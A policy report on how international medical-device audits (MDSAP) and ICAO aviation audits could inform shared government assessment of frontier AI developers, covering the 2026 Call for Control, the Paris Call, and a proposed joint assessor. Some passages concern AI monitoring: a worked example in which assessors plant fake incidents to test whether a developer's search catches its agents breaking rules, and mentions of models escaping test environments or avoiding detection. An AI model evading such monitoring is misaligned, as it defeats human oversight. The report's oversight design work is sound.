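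A manufacturer hires an auditing organization for a three-year cycle, with a full audit in the first year and a partial audit in each of the next two. The auditors work through a fixed list of tasks, most of which come from ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices.

According to FDA training slides, some of the regulators had not adopted the standard as their own law, and each had further rules on matters such as reporting injuries. The auditors therefore also check the national rules of every member country where the manufacturer sells or plans to sell. If a company sells in Australia, Canada and the United States, but its procedure for reporting injuries mentions only the last two, the same audit can find that it meets the Canadian and American reporting rules but breaks Australia's.

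A certificate shows that the company's system met the requirements when the auditors visited, but not that a particular pacemaker is safe, and regulators still approve products separately. An audit of an AI developer differs from an evaluation of one of its models in a similar way.

### How a failure gets its grade

Auditors grade each failure to meet a requirement from 1 to 5, with 5 the most serious. The method comes from the Global Harmonization Task Force, an earlier group of regulators and companies. Its *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012) explains that the group considered the usual labels of "major" and "minor" too crude for regulators in different countries to exchange.

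The programme's own version of the rules is in MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021). A failure starts at 3 points if it concerns a part of the standard that directly affects the safety or performance of devices, such as design or production. It starts at 1 point if the effect is indirect, as with most record-keeping. The auditor then adds a point for each of the following:

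- The company failed the same requirement in an audit within the previous three years.
- The company has no documented procedure for the requirement and also failed to carry it out.
- A device that did not meet its requirements reached the market.

The highest possible total is 6, which auditors record as 5.

In one of GHTF's worked examples, a manufacturer had a procedure for controlling its suppliers but did not follow it. A supplier changed a specification, nobody caught the change, and the manufacturer shipped a faulty product in September 2011. Auditors had already found a failure under the same clause in 2010. In a second example, the manufacturer switched suppliers without the required approval. This was also a repeat failure, but there was no evidence that a faulty product had reached the market.

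| | Faulty product shipped | New supplier not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on safety or performance | 3 | 3 |
| Repeat failure | 1 | 1 |
| No procedure and no action | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty device on the market | 1 | 0 |
| **Grade** | **5** | **4** |

MDSAP's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022) requires the auditor to alert all the regulators within five working days of the end of the audit if it results in one grade 5 or three grade 4s. The auditor must also send an alert after finding fraud, counterfeit products or a threat to public health. If the auditor sends an alert, the full report is due within 45 days instead of the usual 90.

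The grade changes only if the manufacturer wins an appeal, not if it fixes the problem afterwards, so regulators can see how serious the problem was when the auditors arrived. METR achieved something similar by publishing two versions of one review of Anthropic.

Grading leaves some room for judgment because many failures could fall under more than one clause, and the choice of clause can decide whether the grade starts at 1 or 3. According to MDSAP, auditors in such cases should choose the requirement that produces the highest grade, which makes it harder to favour a client.

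The guidelines are less clear on repeat failures. One passage counts failures from any audit in the past three years, while another refers to audits by the same organisation. A manufacturer that changed auditors might therefore argue that its earlier failures no longer count.

### What each regulator does with the report

The regulators deliberately left an overall grade off the form that auditors send them. Each regulator reads the list of failures and makes its own decision. The table draws on MDSAP's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) and on slides from the 2026 workshop.

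| Regulator | How it uses the audit | Where it still makes its own checks or sets conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | As part of the evidence for allowing a device on the market | The audit must have covered Australian rules |
| Brazil | In place of its own inspection before it certifies makers of higher-risk devices | It ignores the audit if the maker failed Brazil's last inspection, until the maker passes a new one |
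| Canada | As a condition of a licence for every class of device except the lowest-risk one | It accepts no other certificate |
| Japan | To excuse a site from an on-site inspection or replace much of the paperwork | It makes exceptions for sites that use human or animal tissue and for some others |
| United States | In place of routine inspections | It still inspects when it suspects a problem, and before some approvals |

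Brazil may respond quickly to an alert by opening an investigation, suspending a product or sending its own inspectors. The FDA can use an audit report to support blocking a manufacturer's imports over general manufacturing violations, or to lift the block once the report shows that the company has corrected them. If a whistleblower complains to the FDA, the agency can ask the auditor to look into the specific points raised.

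A country outside the core group can apply the same grades more strictly, as South Korea does. In 2025 its regulator received 54 reports or certificates from the programme, and in 40 of those cases it reviewed documents and skipped the initial on-site inspection. However, it requires an inspection if the audit found one grade 5 or two grade 4s, a threshold it could set without persuading anyone else to adopt it. Exactly two grade 4s would therefore lead to a factory inspection for Korea but would not trigger an alert to the five members.

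### Supervising auditors whom the manufacturer pays

The manufacturer chooses its auditor and negotiates the price, and the regulators take no part in the contract. This creates the same conflict of interest that Scholl warned about for a market of private AI verifiers.

The regulators limit the problem by auditing the auditors. They assess each auditing organisation every year in a four-year cycle, at its head office and other important locations. They also attend some of its audits, called witnessed audits. According to a presentation by Brazil's regulator at the workshop, an auditor has three witnessed audits before full recognition and more later. The regulators' staff watch without helping or interfering, then judge whether the auditors did their job properly. They leave the verdict on the manufacturer to the auditors.

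Other rules limit what auditors can compete on. A formula based on the number of tasks sets the length of an audit, so a company cannot simply choose an auditor that offers a shorter one. All auditors use the same report template, and the regulators can withdraw recognition from those that perform badly.

One weakness of witnessed audits is that people work more carefully when someone is watching. Regulators could also attend only a small fraction of the 31,426 audits carried out between January 2018 and May 2025, more than 4,000 a year. But they also read the reports and still carry out some inspections themselves, so an auditor that overlooks serious failures always risks being caught.

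Having many clients probably also protects the auditors' independence. The 15 organisations share more than 7,000 sites, an average of nearly 500 each, so most of them can afford to lose a client over a harsh report. An assessor of frontier AI developers has only a few possible clients and would lose a large part of its market if one of them left.

### Canada's requirement and its costs

Canada is the only member that makes the audit compulsory. Its regulations already required makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to hold a certificate of compliance with ISO 13485 (Health Canada, 2018). Health Canada's *Notice* then announced that from 1 January 2019 the department would accept only certificates from the new programme, even from companies that sell nowhere else. A manufacturer cannot legally sell such devices in Canada without one (RAPS, *Canada completes transition to MDSAP*).

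Participation has grown from 229 sites to more than 7,000. Ishibashi reports 7,357, and the FDA reported 7,646 at the same workshop, probably because it counted on a different date. Canada's requirement is likely a major cause of this growth. Only 53% of participating sites are registered with the FDA, so avoiding routine American inspections is unlikely to have been the main attraction for the rest. Growth was also sharpest early on, apparently in the months around Canada's deadline.

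Canada's experience is encouraging for middle powers. Canada's market is much smaller than the American one, but Canada could refuse to license a device, and thousands of manufacturers apparently chose to be audited rather than lose sales there. Other regulators then benefited from audits they had not required. In 2025, for example, companies in the programme accounted for 37% of the product entries on US import records for medical devices.

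*Barrier to Entry*, an article critical of the requirement, cites reports that fees are often two to three times higher than under Canada's previous system, with certification commonly costing $35,000 to $80,000 a year. It says the requirement has limited Canadians' access to hypoglossal nerve stimulation, an implant that treats sleep apnoea. A large company can spread the fee across five markets, but a small company that wants to enter only Canada still has to pay for the whole international programme.

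Companies that sell in several countries seem more satisfied. In a 2024 survey in Japan, 85% of respondents said the programme had let them reduce on-site audits, and 67.5% saw a cost benefit. The sample may have been very small, since 40 respondents could produce both percentages exactly.

These figures show that regulators use the reports and that many companies undergo fewer inspections, but they don't show that patients are safer. Measuring the effect on safety would require comparing recalls or injuries between manufacturers inside and outside the programme, while allowing for the possibility that better-run companies joined first.

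### How ICAO audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets safety standards for international flights. Each government licenses and supervises its own airlines. ICAO audits whether the government can do this, but does not approve airlines itself.

Its auditors examine eight elements of a supervision system, including legislation, qualified staff, and the ability to inspect airlines and resolve problems. They do this across eight areas, such as pilot licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness and accident investigation (Alblowi, 2021, *USOAP-CMA*). In each area, they work through a list of protocol questions. For example, they might ask whether the aviation authority has enough qualified inspectors, then check its staff records and inspection files.

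A country's effective implementation score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. If 800 questions apply and 600 answers are satisfactory, the score is 75%. Every question counts equally, so a missing guidance document lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect aircraft. A government with a fairly good score may still have a dangerous gap, so the score alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to let its airlines land.

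ICAO issues a "significant safety concern" when a government allows an airline or other licence holder to keep operating without meeting minimum international standards, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO first gives the government a chance to respond, then informs all its member states through a secure website. If the problem remains unresolved after 90 days, ICAO also tells the public.

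By 1 January 2025, ICAO's safety audits had covered 187 countries, or 97% of its members, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. ICAO shares detailed results with member governments and publishes the scores.

A government can sometimes resolve a safety concern without building an aviation authority that will prevent the next one. In 2018, ICAO began monitoring such countries even after they had resolved the concern, and giving other governments more information about them (ICAO's *Safety Monitoring*). An AI assessor might need a similar rule, because a developer can block one route out of a test environment without getting better at finding other routes.

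### From audit findings to limits on flights

ICAO cannot ban an airline. Governments do that, and the United States and the EU have the best-known systems.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated other countries' aviation authorities since 1992. Its inspectors apply the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards but do their own assessment. A country that meets the standards gets Category 1, and one that doesn't gets Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines also have to stop selling seats under their own flight numbers on that country's planes. The rating applies to every airline from the country, including those with excellent safety records.

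The EU published its first air safety list in 2006. The Commission can ban a single airline or every airline a particular government certifies, and it can impose partial restrictions. It considers ICAO's findings along with other evidence, such as inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports, and consults a committee of national experts. Its decision binds every member state, so an airline cannot avoid a ban by flying to a different EU country.

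These restrictions work because they penalize airlines for the failures of the aviation authority that supervises them. This gives the airlines and the tourism industry a reason to press their government for reform, so a foreign regulator does not have to persuade the government alone.

### Thailand's downgrade

In January 2015, ICAO audited Thailand and found serious weaknesses in how its Department of Civil Aviation certified airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines in March. ICAO did not publish its concern until 18 June, after Thailand had missed the deadline for resolving it.

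The Thai government replaced the department with a new regulator in October and began recertifying its international airlines from scratch. The FAA did its own assessment and lowered Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December. The EU reviewed Thailand's airlines that month and added none of them to its list.

In September 2017 the new Thai regulator suspended international flights by airlines that had not yet passed the new certification. ICAO lifted its safety concern the following month, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until April 2025.

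Governments with access to the same audit therefore reached different decisions and kept them for very different lengths of time. The FAA kept Thailand's rating low for seven and a half years after ICAO was satisfied. The FAA may have found problems that ICAO had not, or neither the FAA nor Thailand may have treated a new assessment as urgent, since Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States in October 2015.

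For that reason, the American downgrade probably had less commercial effect than the Japanese and South Korean restrictions, which affected airlines planning to expand there. It also came after Thailand had begun its reforms, which suggests that ICAO's warning and the loss of nearby routes did more than the FAA to prompt them, though these pressures are hard to separate from the government's own embarrassment.

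### What would work for AI developers

The format of the device audits would transfer fairly easily to AI. An assessor could give governments a list of graded failures with no overall verdict, and each government could set its own threshold for acting. A deadline for urgent notices would also help. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach about four weeks after recording it, whereas a device auditor has five working days to report a comparable finding. The grades would need rules that suit AI, because it is easier to identify a faulty device that has left the factory than a model that misbehaves once in a million runs.

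Governments could also attend audits of AI developers to see whether a private assessor does its job. They could judge this only if they had staff who could do the audit themselves. The FDA and its partners had experienced inspectors before they handed routine work to private companies. UK AISI has such staff for AI, but most governments do not.

The lack of a settled standard is a bigger obstacle. Device regulators had ISO 13485 before they designed a shared audit, and they still took about seven years to get from a working group to Canada's requirement. The International Network's guidance on testing models does not yet cover safeguards or most problems with agents. Governments might do better to begin with company procedures, by checking whether a developer keeps complete incident records, informs victims promptly and follows its own safety policy. These procedures are closer to what device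 auditors already check, and there is less scientific disagreement about them.

Procedures also go out of date more slowly than test results. An annual audit suits a factory that makes the same pump for years, but not a developer that keeps replacing its models. An auditor who examined how Anthropic decides whether a new model is safe enough to use internally would learn something that still applied to the next model, provided the company still followed the same process.

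The power to exclude a supplier is harder to reproduce for frontier AI. If Canada refuses a licence for a pump, hospitals can often buy another, and passengers can usually fly with a different airline. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a government that banned one would cut its own businesses off from a product they may already depend on. The threat to withdraw a model under the EU's AI Act is therefore much less credible than the threat to ban one foreign airline.

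Another difference from aviation is that ICAO examines governments, while most plans for AI would examine companies. An ICAO-style audit would assess whether the host state has laws on frontier AI, enough qualified inspectors and the power to make a developer fix a problem. The United States would probably have scored badly at the end of 2026, when CAISI's testing was voluntary and Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. Such an audit would require access to far fewer trade secrets than an inspection of OpenAI, but it would not show a foreign ministry whether OpenAI's monitoring works.

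It would also be difficult to get the United States to agree to one. Countries accept ICAO's audits partly because aircraft fly in both directions between them, so each government wants to know how well the others supervise the planes that land at its airports. The United States mostly exports frontier AI. The US government would learn little useful from an audit of how Canada or Australia supervises frontier developers, because neither country has a leading developer.

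## Plans for a coalition of governments to share assessments

Between 2023 and late 2026, researchers, developers and governments proposed several ways to share assessments of frontier AI. The proposals differ most in who would belong. One would have developers and evaluators as members, another would have allies led by the United States, and a third would admit only governments willing to keep non-compliant companies out of their markets. None had produced a joint assessor by early December 2026, although heads of government had signed two of the proposals.

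### A consortium of evaluators and a US-led coalition

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed an organisation of AI developers and outside evaluators. They listed six outside evaluators known at the time and thought the field lacked variety. Those working with leading developers seemed to look only at extreme dangers and neglect wider harms, such as damage to financial systems or international stability. They also warned of badly allocated effort, barriers to sharing knowledge and races to the bottom.

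The consortium would set priorities, delegate evaluations, accredit evaluators and act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and regulators. If five developers, six evaluators and ten regulators each dealt directly with every organisation in the other two groups, they would need 140 separate relationships. They would need only 21 if they all dealt with one consortium instead.

The weakness is that developers would belong to the consortium that organises their assessment. Governments would get coordinated evaluations, but the consortium would not by itself give them any say over a developer that ignored the results.

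Developers proposed their own plans at a closed-door lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. According to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada backed the idea. Sam Altman called for an international testing forum, which is closer to a joint assessment. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

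A US-led coalition would include the only government that can compel most of the leading developers to cooperate, but the US would probably also control what the other members saw. Five days before the lunch, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of Fable 5, so the other leaders had a recent example of how it might use that control.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

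Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks".
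2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

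Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. The 22 leaders on the official list are Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the EU, probably because it counts Finland twice. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the right total but calls Singapore the only Asian signatory, although Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

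The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. Only five of the International Network's ten members did: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The other five included Britain and the United States, whose institutes have tested many unreleased models.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). The nuclear agency's inspectors work under agreements with the states they inspect. An AI agency would need a similar agreement with the United States to enter the premises of most leading developers. The Call does not create such an agency. It is not binding, sets no thresholds and requires no testing (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI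 models* (2026)).

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the signatories chose the wrong remedy. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws on AI and hacking now. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

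Enforcing existing law would be faster than negotiating an agreement to share assessments, at least in the EU, where the Commission already has the power to test models. But a Commission investigation would not entitle governments outside the EU, such as those of Canada and Kenya, to see the results. They would still need an arrangement of their own, which they could negotiate while the Commission enforces the law.

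### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France, which had not signed the Call for Control at its launch, organised a meeting that included the companies. About 50 people took part on 9 November, some by video. They included Altman, Amodei, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The article's list of participants includes the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but nobody from the EU. The meeting ended with a declaration known as the Paris Call.

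Official sources differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Canada describes its list as still changing, so the Dutch total of nine is probably more accurate.

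The Dutch list also has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list has those nine and Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits without explanation. It also names four civil society groups, including SaferAI and Bengio's organisation, LawZero.

Five governments signed both Calls at or just after their launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Scott, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

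| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list |
| Testing before release | Companies should make it mandatory | No explicit requirement |
| Outside evaluation | Evaluators should have enough access to assess risks | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
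| Publication | Companies' safety protocols should be transparent | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | Signatories will work on reporting and early warning, and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Institution | UN members should explore creating one | Existing networks, including the International Network, should make results easier to compare |

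The Paris Call asks for less than the Call for Control, probably because companies had to agree to it. Its promise on outside evaluation has a second qualification, that the evaluation must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so OpenAI could sign it and still keep its rule that assessors may speak only to approved employees.

Some of the other commitments are more demanding. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, though this adds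 little where those standards are weak or absent.

### Findings in a shared repository

For a joint assessment, the signatories' most useful promise is to publish the non-sensitive findings of "our evaluations" in a standardised format and to create a shared repository that anyone can read. The repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Global News suggests that a common format would be clearer than the cryptic warnings AI companies often give about their own models.

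The format would need to include much more than a score. For example, institutes in the International Network got three different scores for one model on a reading test. Those scores would look comparable in a repository that did not record how each institute had prompted the model.

The Paris Call does not make anyone responsible for the format or the repository. It is also unclear whether "our evaluations" include those that a developer commissions from a private assessor. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

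The limit to non-sensitive findings is reasonable in principle, since nobody should publish instructions for making a pathogen. But the Paris Call doesn't define "sensitive" or specify who decides. Anthropic could therefore redact another report as heavily as METR's autumn study was, without breaking the declaration.

This limit would probably also make the repository too reassuring, because a test that finds nothing is usually safe to publish and one that finds a new way to attack a power grid is not. A ministry might therefore see nine good results for a model without knowing that a tenth evaluation had gone badly.

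The signatories could reduce this problem by creating an entry for every evaluation, even when they withhold the result. The entry would give the subject, the reason for withholding the result, who decided to withhold it and when they will review that decision. The ministry would then at least know which evaluations to ask about.

Governments would also need a separate route for the confidential findings. The closest passage in the Paris Call is on incidents, which also covers "material precursor signals of serious harm" and mentions sharing between governments. A dangerous test result could count as such a signal. But the signatories only recognise the value of strengthening these arrangements, which does not oblige any of them to share such a result with a partner.

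### The criticism that nobody can enforce it

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the declaration, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary commitments had failed before.

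The criticism is fair for the developers' promises. A company that refuses an evaluator can say that access was not appropriate, and the declaration gives nobody the authority to overrule it. The repository depends less on enforcement, because the nine governments could start it with their own institutes' evaluations and with models that anyone can download.

The governments may not want common enforcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Britain's Andy Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Under both positions, governments could share findings and decide separately how to act on them, as medical device regulators do.

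### Making market access conditional on audits

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argue in a Project Syndicate commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), that a coalition of middle powers should open its combined markets only to developers that meet agreed safety requirements. These would include mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents.

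LaForge and Orr want the coalition to agree, in time for the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027, on a programme and on limits that no developer may cross. They accept that agreement will be difficult, but cite cooperation on nuclear safety, pandemics and the climate as precedents.

Their plan depends on countries that had so far been cautious. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members as having enough influence together. Of the five outside the EU, only South Africa signed the Call for Control at its launch. Japan later signed the Paris Call. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call for Control by the end of October, but endorsing a statement is much easier for a government than keeping a popular product out of its market.

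The EU would also have to join as a bloc for most purposes, because only the Commission can request a general-purpose model's withdrawal under the AI Act. The Commission already has powers similar to those LaForge and Orr recommend. Countries outside the EU could start by adopting compatible laws and accepting the same audit, so that a developer would face one set of tests instead of six. Developers might still not believe a threat to exclude them.

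### How a joint body could work

A coalition would first have to decide whether to employ its own assessors or use outside ones. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares the options for designing tests, and much of its reasoning also applies to carrying them out. Government staff can use classified information and do not depend on AI companies, but they are expensive and do little to help the wider field develop. Contractors bring specialised skills but require more coordination. Independent groups with grants can try experimental methods and replicate each other's work, but governments have less control over its quality. AI companies have the expertise and access but also a conflict of interest.

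These trade-offs favour a mixed team in which permanent public staff would choose the questions, negotiate access and judge the results, while contractors ran most of the tests. The need for security clearance should not rule out many contractors. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a large proportion of tests for biological risk can avoid classified material, for example by measuring how well a model helps with laboratory troubleshooting.

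One permanent team would learn how each developer works. A second team could check only the findings that could change a member's decision, repeating the work behind them without seeing the first team's conclusion. Moving assessors to a different company after a set period, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend, would also help keep them from becoming too close to the company they assess.

The body would record each finding on a common template. In the example below, assessors planted fake incidents in the records of an invented developer's AI agents to see whether the developer's own search would find them.

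| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and dates | Internal coding agents, 1–19 March |
| Question | Can the company find cases in which its agents broke the rules? |
| Access refused | Records of one research team; the company cited trade secrets |
| Finding | The company's search missed 7 of 20 planted incidents |
| Severity | 4 out of 5 |
| Confidence | Moderate; the sample is small, and planted incidents may differ from real ones |
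| Company reply | Pending |
| Withheld from the public | The kinds of incident the search missed |
| Dissent | One assessor would give a severity of 3 |
| Valid until | June, or the next change to the search software |

The field for refused access gives a developer a reason to cooperate, because ten governments will see any refusal. It also keeps readers from assuming that the assessors examined every team and found problems only in the ones they mention.

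Assessors need to explain their confidence in a finding as well as label it. If the company's search misses 7 of 20 incidents, the observed failure rate is 35%, but with so few trials the true rate for incidents of this kind could plausibly be between about 15% and 60%. The finding is good evidence of a serious weakness but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

The public and confidential versions of an assessment should report the same severity, confidence and dissent. The confidential version would add details that could help an attacker or help a model avoid detection. If the body could soften the public version, developers would have a reason to lobby for that, and outside researchers could not rely on the public version.

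Member governments should not vote on the wording of findings. If all ten had to approve a finding, the government most anxious to please the developer or the United States could weaken it for everyone. A government that disagrees with a finding could instead attach a signed objection, as the assessors do when they disagree with each other.

Bilateral talks need stricter rules, because the findings would be worth something in a negotiation. The United States might offer one member early access to a new model in return for delaying a report. The members could agree on these rules in advance:

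- A government may use the public version freely but needs the body's permission to show anyone the confidential one.
- It tells the other members when it raises a finding with the host state or the developer.
- It may offer to change its own response, such as lifting a ban, but never to change, delay or suppress a finding.
- Assessors explain the evidence if both sides ask, but take no part in the bargaining.

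The third rule is the most important because it lets a government negotiate without making the assessment part of the deal.

### Who would pay

Member governments could pay for the body from their own budgets, which would keep it independent of the developers and let members choose the subjects. But a new government might cancel its country's contribution, and the largest contributor would probably expect more influence. Philanthropy could start work faster and already supports METR, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to sustain the whole field.

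A developer could also pay its assessor directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture. This makes funds available whenever there is work to do, but it creates a conflict of interest.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to avoid that conflict. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion in 2025, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie compare the contributions to the average fee that a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, pays its financial auditors.

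The fund would set standards for assessors, such as experience with adversarial testing and good internal security. It would also need a protected way for them to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. An assessor could then publish a harsh finding without losing its fee.

The developers could still stop contributing together if they disliked several reports in a row, since the proposal does not oblige them to pay. A law could make contributions compulsory, but it would take time to pass. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, could provide the initial funding, which might give developers too much influence over the rules.

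A joint body could combine two of these sources. Member governments would pay the permanent staff, so that the body could survive if developers withdrew. A pooled fund would pay for contractors and computing. Donors could support research into better methods, where a sudden loss of money would do less damage.

### What fifty assessors would cost ten governments

UK AISI's funding and staffing allow a rough cost estimate. The Star reported £360 million in government funding for the institute, which had just over 100 technical staff at the start of 2026. If the money were for a single year, that would be about £3.6 million per technical employee, which is implausible even with expensive computing. The funding probably covers several years, but the exact period is unclear, so the estimate should be a range.

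| Years covered | Annual budget | Cost per technical employee | Team of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £120 million | £1.2 million | £60 million |
| 4 | £90 million | £0.9 million | £45 million |
| 6 | £60 million | £0.6 million | £30 million |

These figures divide the institute's whole budget, including computing, research grants and support staff, by its number of technical employees, so they are not salaries. They may be too high for a body that awards no grants, and a growing institute's staff numbers would also have varied from year to year.

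At the middle estimate of £45 million a year, 30 of the 50 assessors could work in teams of six, one for each of five developers. Each team would be as large as METR's team at Anthropic. The other 20 assessors could repeat important tests, handle security and brief members. The table divides the annual cost among ten invented countries with a combined GDP of $18 trillion.

| Members | GDP of each | Equal shares | Shares by GDP | Half of each |
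|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $4 trillion | £4.5 million | £10 million | £7.25 million |
| Three | $2 trillion | £4.5 million | £5 million | £4.75 million |
| Three | $1 trillion | £4.5 million | £2.5 million | £3.5 million |
| Two | $0.5 trillion | £4.5 million | £1.25 million | £2.9 million |

Splitting the costs equally would suit a body whose members have an equal say, but the smallest members would pay 3.6 times as much as they would if costs were split by GDP. Under a GDP split, the two largest countries would pay 44% of the bill, and the body would struggle financially if either left. Splitting half the cost equally and half by GDP reduces both problems.

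None of these sums is large for a national government. At about $1.30 to the pound, the team would cost nearly $60 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie's fund could cover that if six companies paid the minimum or two paid the maximum. Hiring 50 suitable people would be harder than paying them, because assessors are scarce.

### One bad finding and three national responses

Suppose the assessors in the earlier example send the developer their draft finding that its search missed 7 of 20 planted incidents. The developer has ten working days to correct errors and ask for redactions. If the assessors had found a real intrusion into someone else's system, they would have warned the victim at once, without waiting for the developer's reply.

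The company responds that three of the missed incidents involved an internal tool it has since switched off. The assessors confirm this and add that the search would have missed 4 of 17 incidents without that tool, but they keep the original result because it was true when they tested. The severity stays at 4. The company also asks them to remove the finding because it would alarm customers. They refuse because embarrassment is not a ground for redaction.

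All ten governments then receive the confidential version on the same day, at a briefing where their specialists can question the assessors. They learn that the search mostly missed cases in which agents had used a colleague's password. The public version, which appears a week later, leaves this out.

**Procurement.** The first government was about to give the developer's agents access to its tax records. It postpones that part of the contract and buys the simpler service, which cannot access personal data. It also keeps its own logs of what the agents do, so it no longer depends on the company's search. The government can do this within days, without a new law.

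**A bilateral request.** The second government already uses the agents in its hospitals and cannot easily stop. It asks the United States to have CAISI repeat the test and share the result, and tells the other nine members about the request. The United States may refuse, but it would have to respond to a specific finding that ten governments have seen, which is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about safety.

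**A condition of sale.** The third government can by law set safety requirements for AI products, and it requires the developer to pass a new test, with at most 1 miss in 20, before selling its next model there. The developer can challenge the decision in court, where the government may have to disclose its evidence. If the case depends on the confidential version, the government could lose or have to reveal which incidents the search misses. So before publication, the assessors should ask whether the public version contains enough evidence to support a legal decision.

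The other seven governments do nothing for now. Perhaps they do not use the agents, or are waiting for the developer to be retested. If the developer passes the retest, the first government can resume its tax project and the third can allow the sale, without either arranging its own tests.

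## How access, mandate and funding affect leverage

The table compares the main arrangements by what assessors can examine, what entitles them to do it, who pays, who controls the published text, and what can happen after a bad result.

| Case | Access | Mandate | Funding | Control of publication | Consequence of an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Internal models, their reasoning and company information | Voluntary; a company could leave unnamed | Mostly donations | METR, after companies' redactions | Publicity |
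| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Contract | Mostly donations | METR, with redactions in narrow categories | Publicity |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and approved staff | Contract | Donations for METR; unclear for the others | Assessors, with redactions of confidential material | Publicity, or changes OpenAI chooses to make |
| International Network's joint tests | Models that were already available | Agreement among governments | Public | The members, who did not match scores to named models in the later exercises | None agreed |
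| UK AISI | Many unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | British government | The institute, though developers may require confidentiality | Developers may fix flaws; Britain can warn its own businesses |
| CAISI | Unreleased American models; downloadable Chinese ones | Voluntary agreements | US government | CAISI | The US government can restrict exports |
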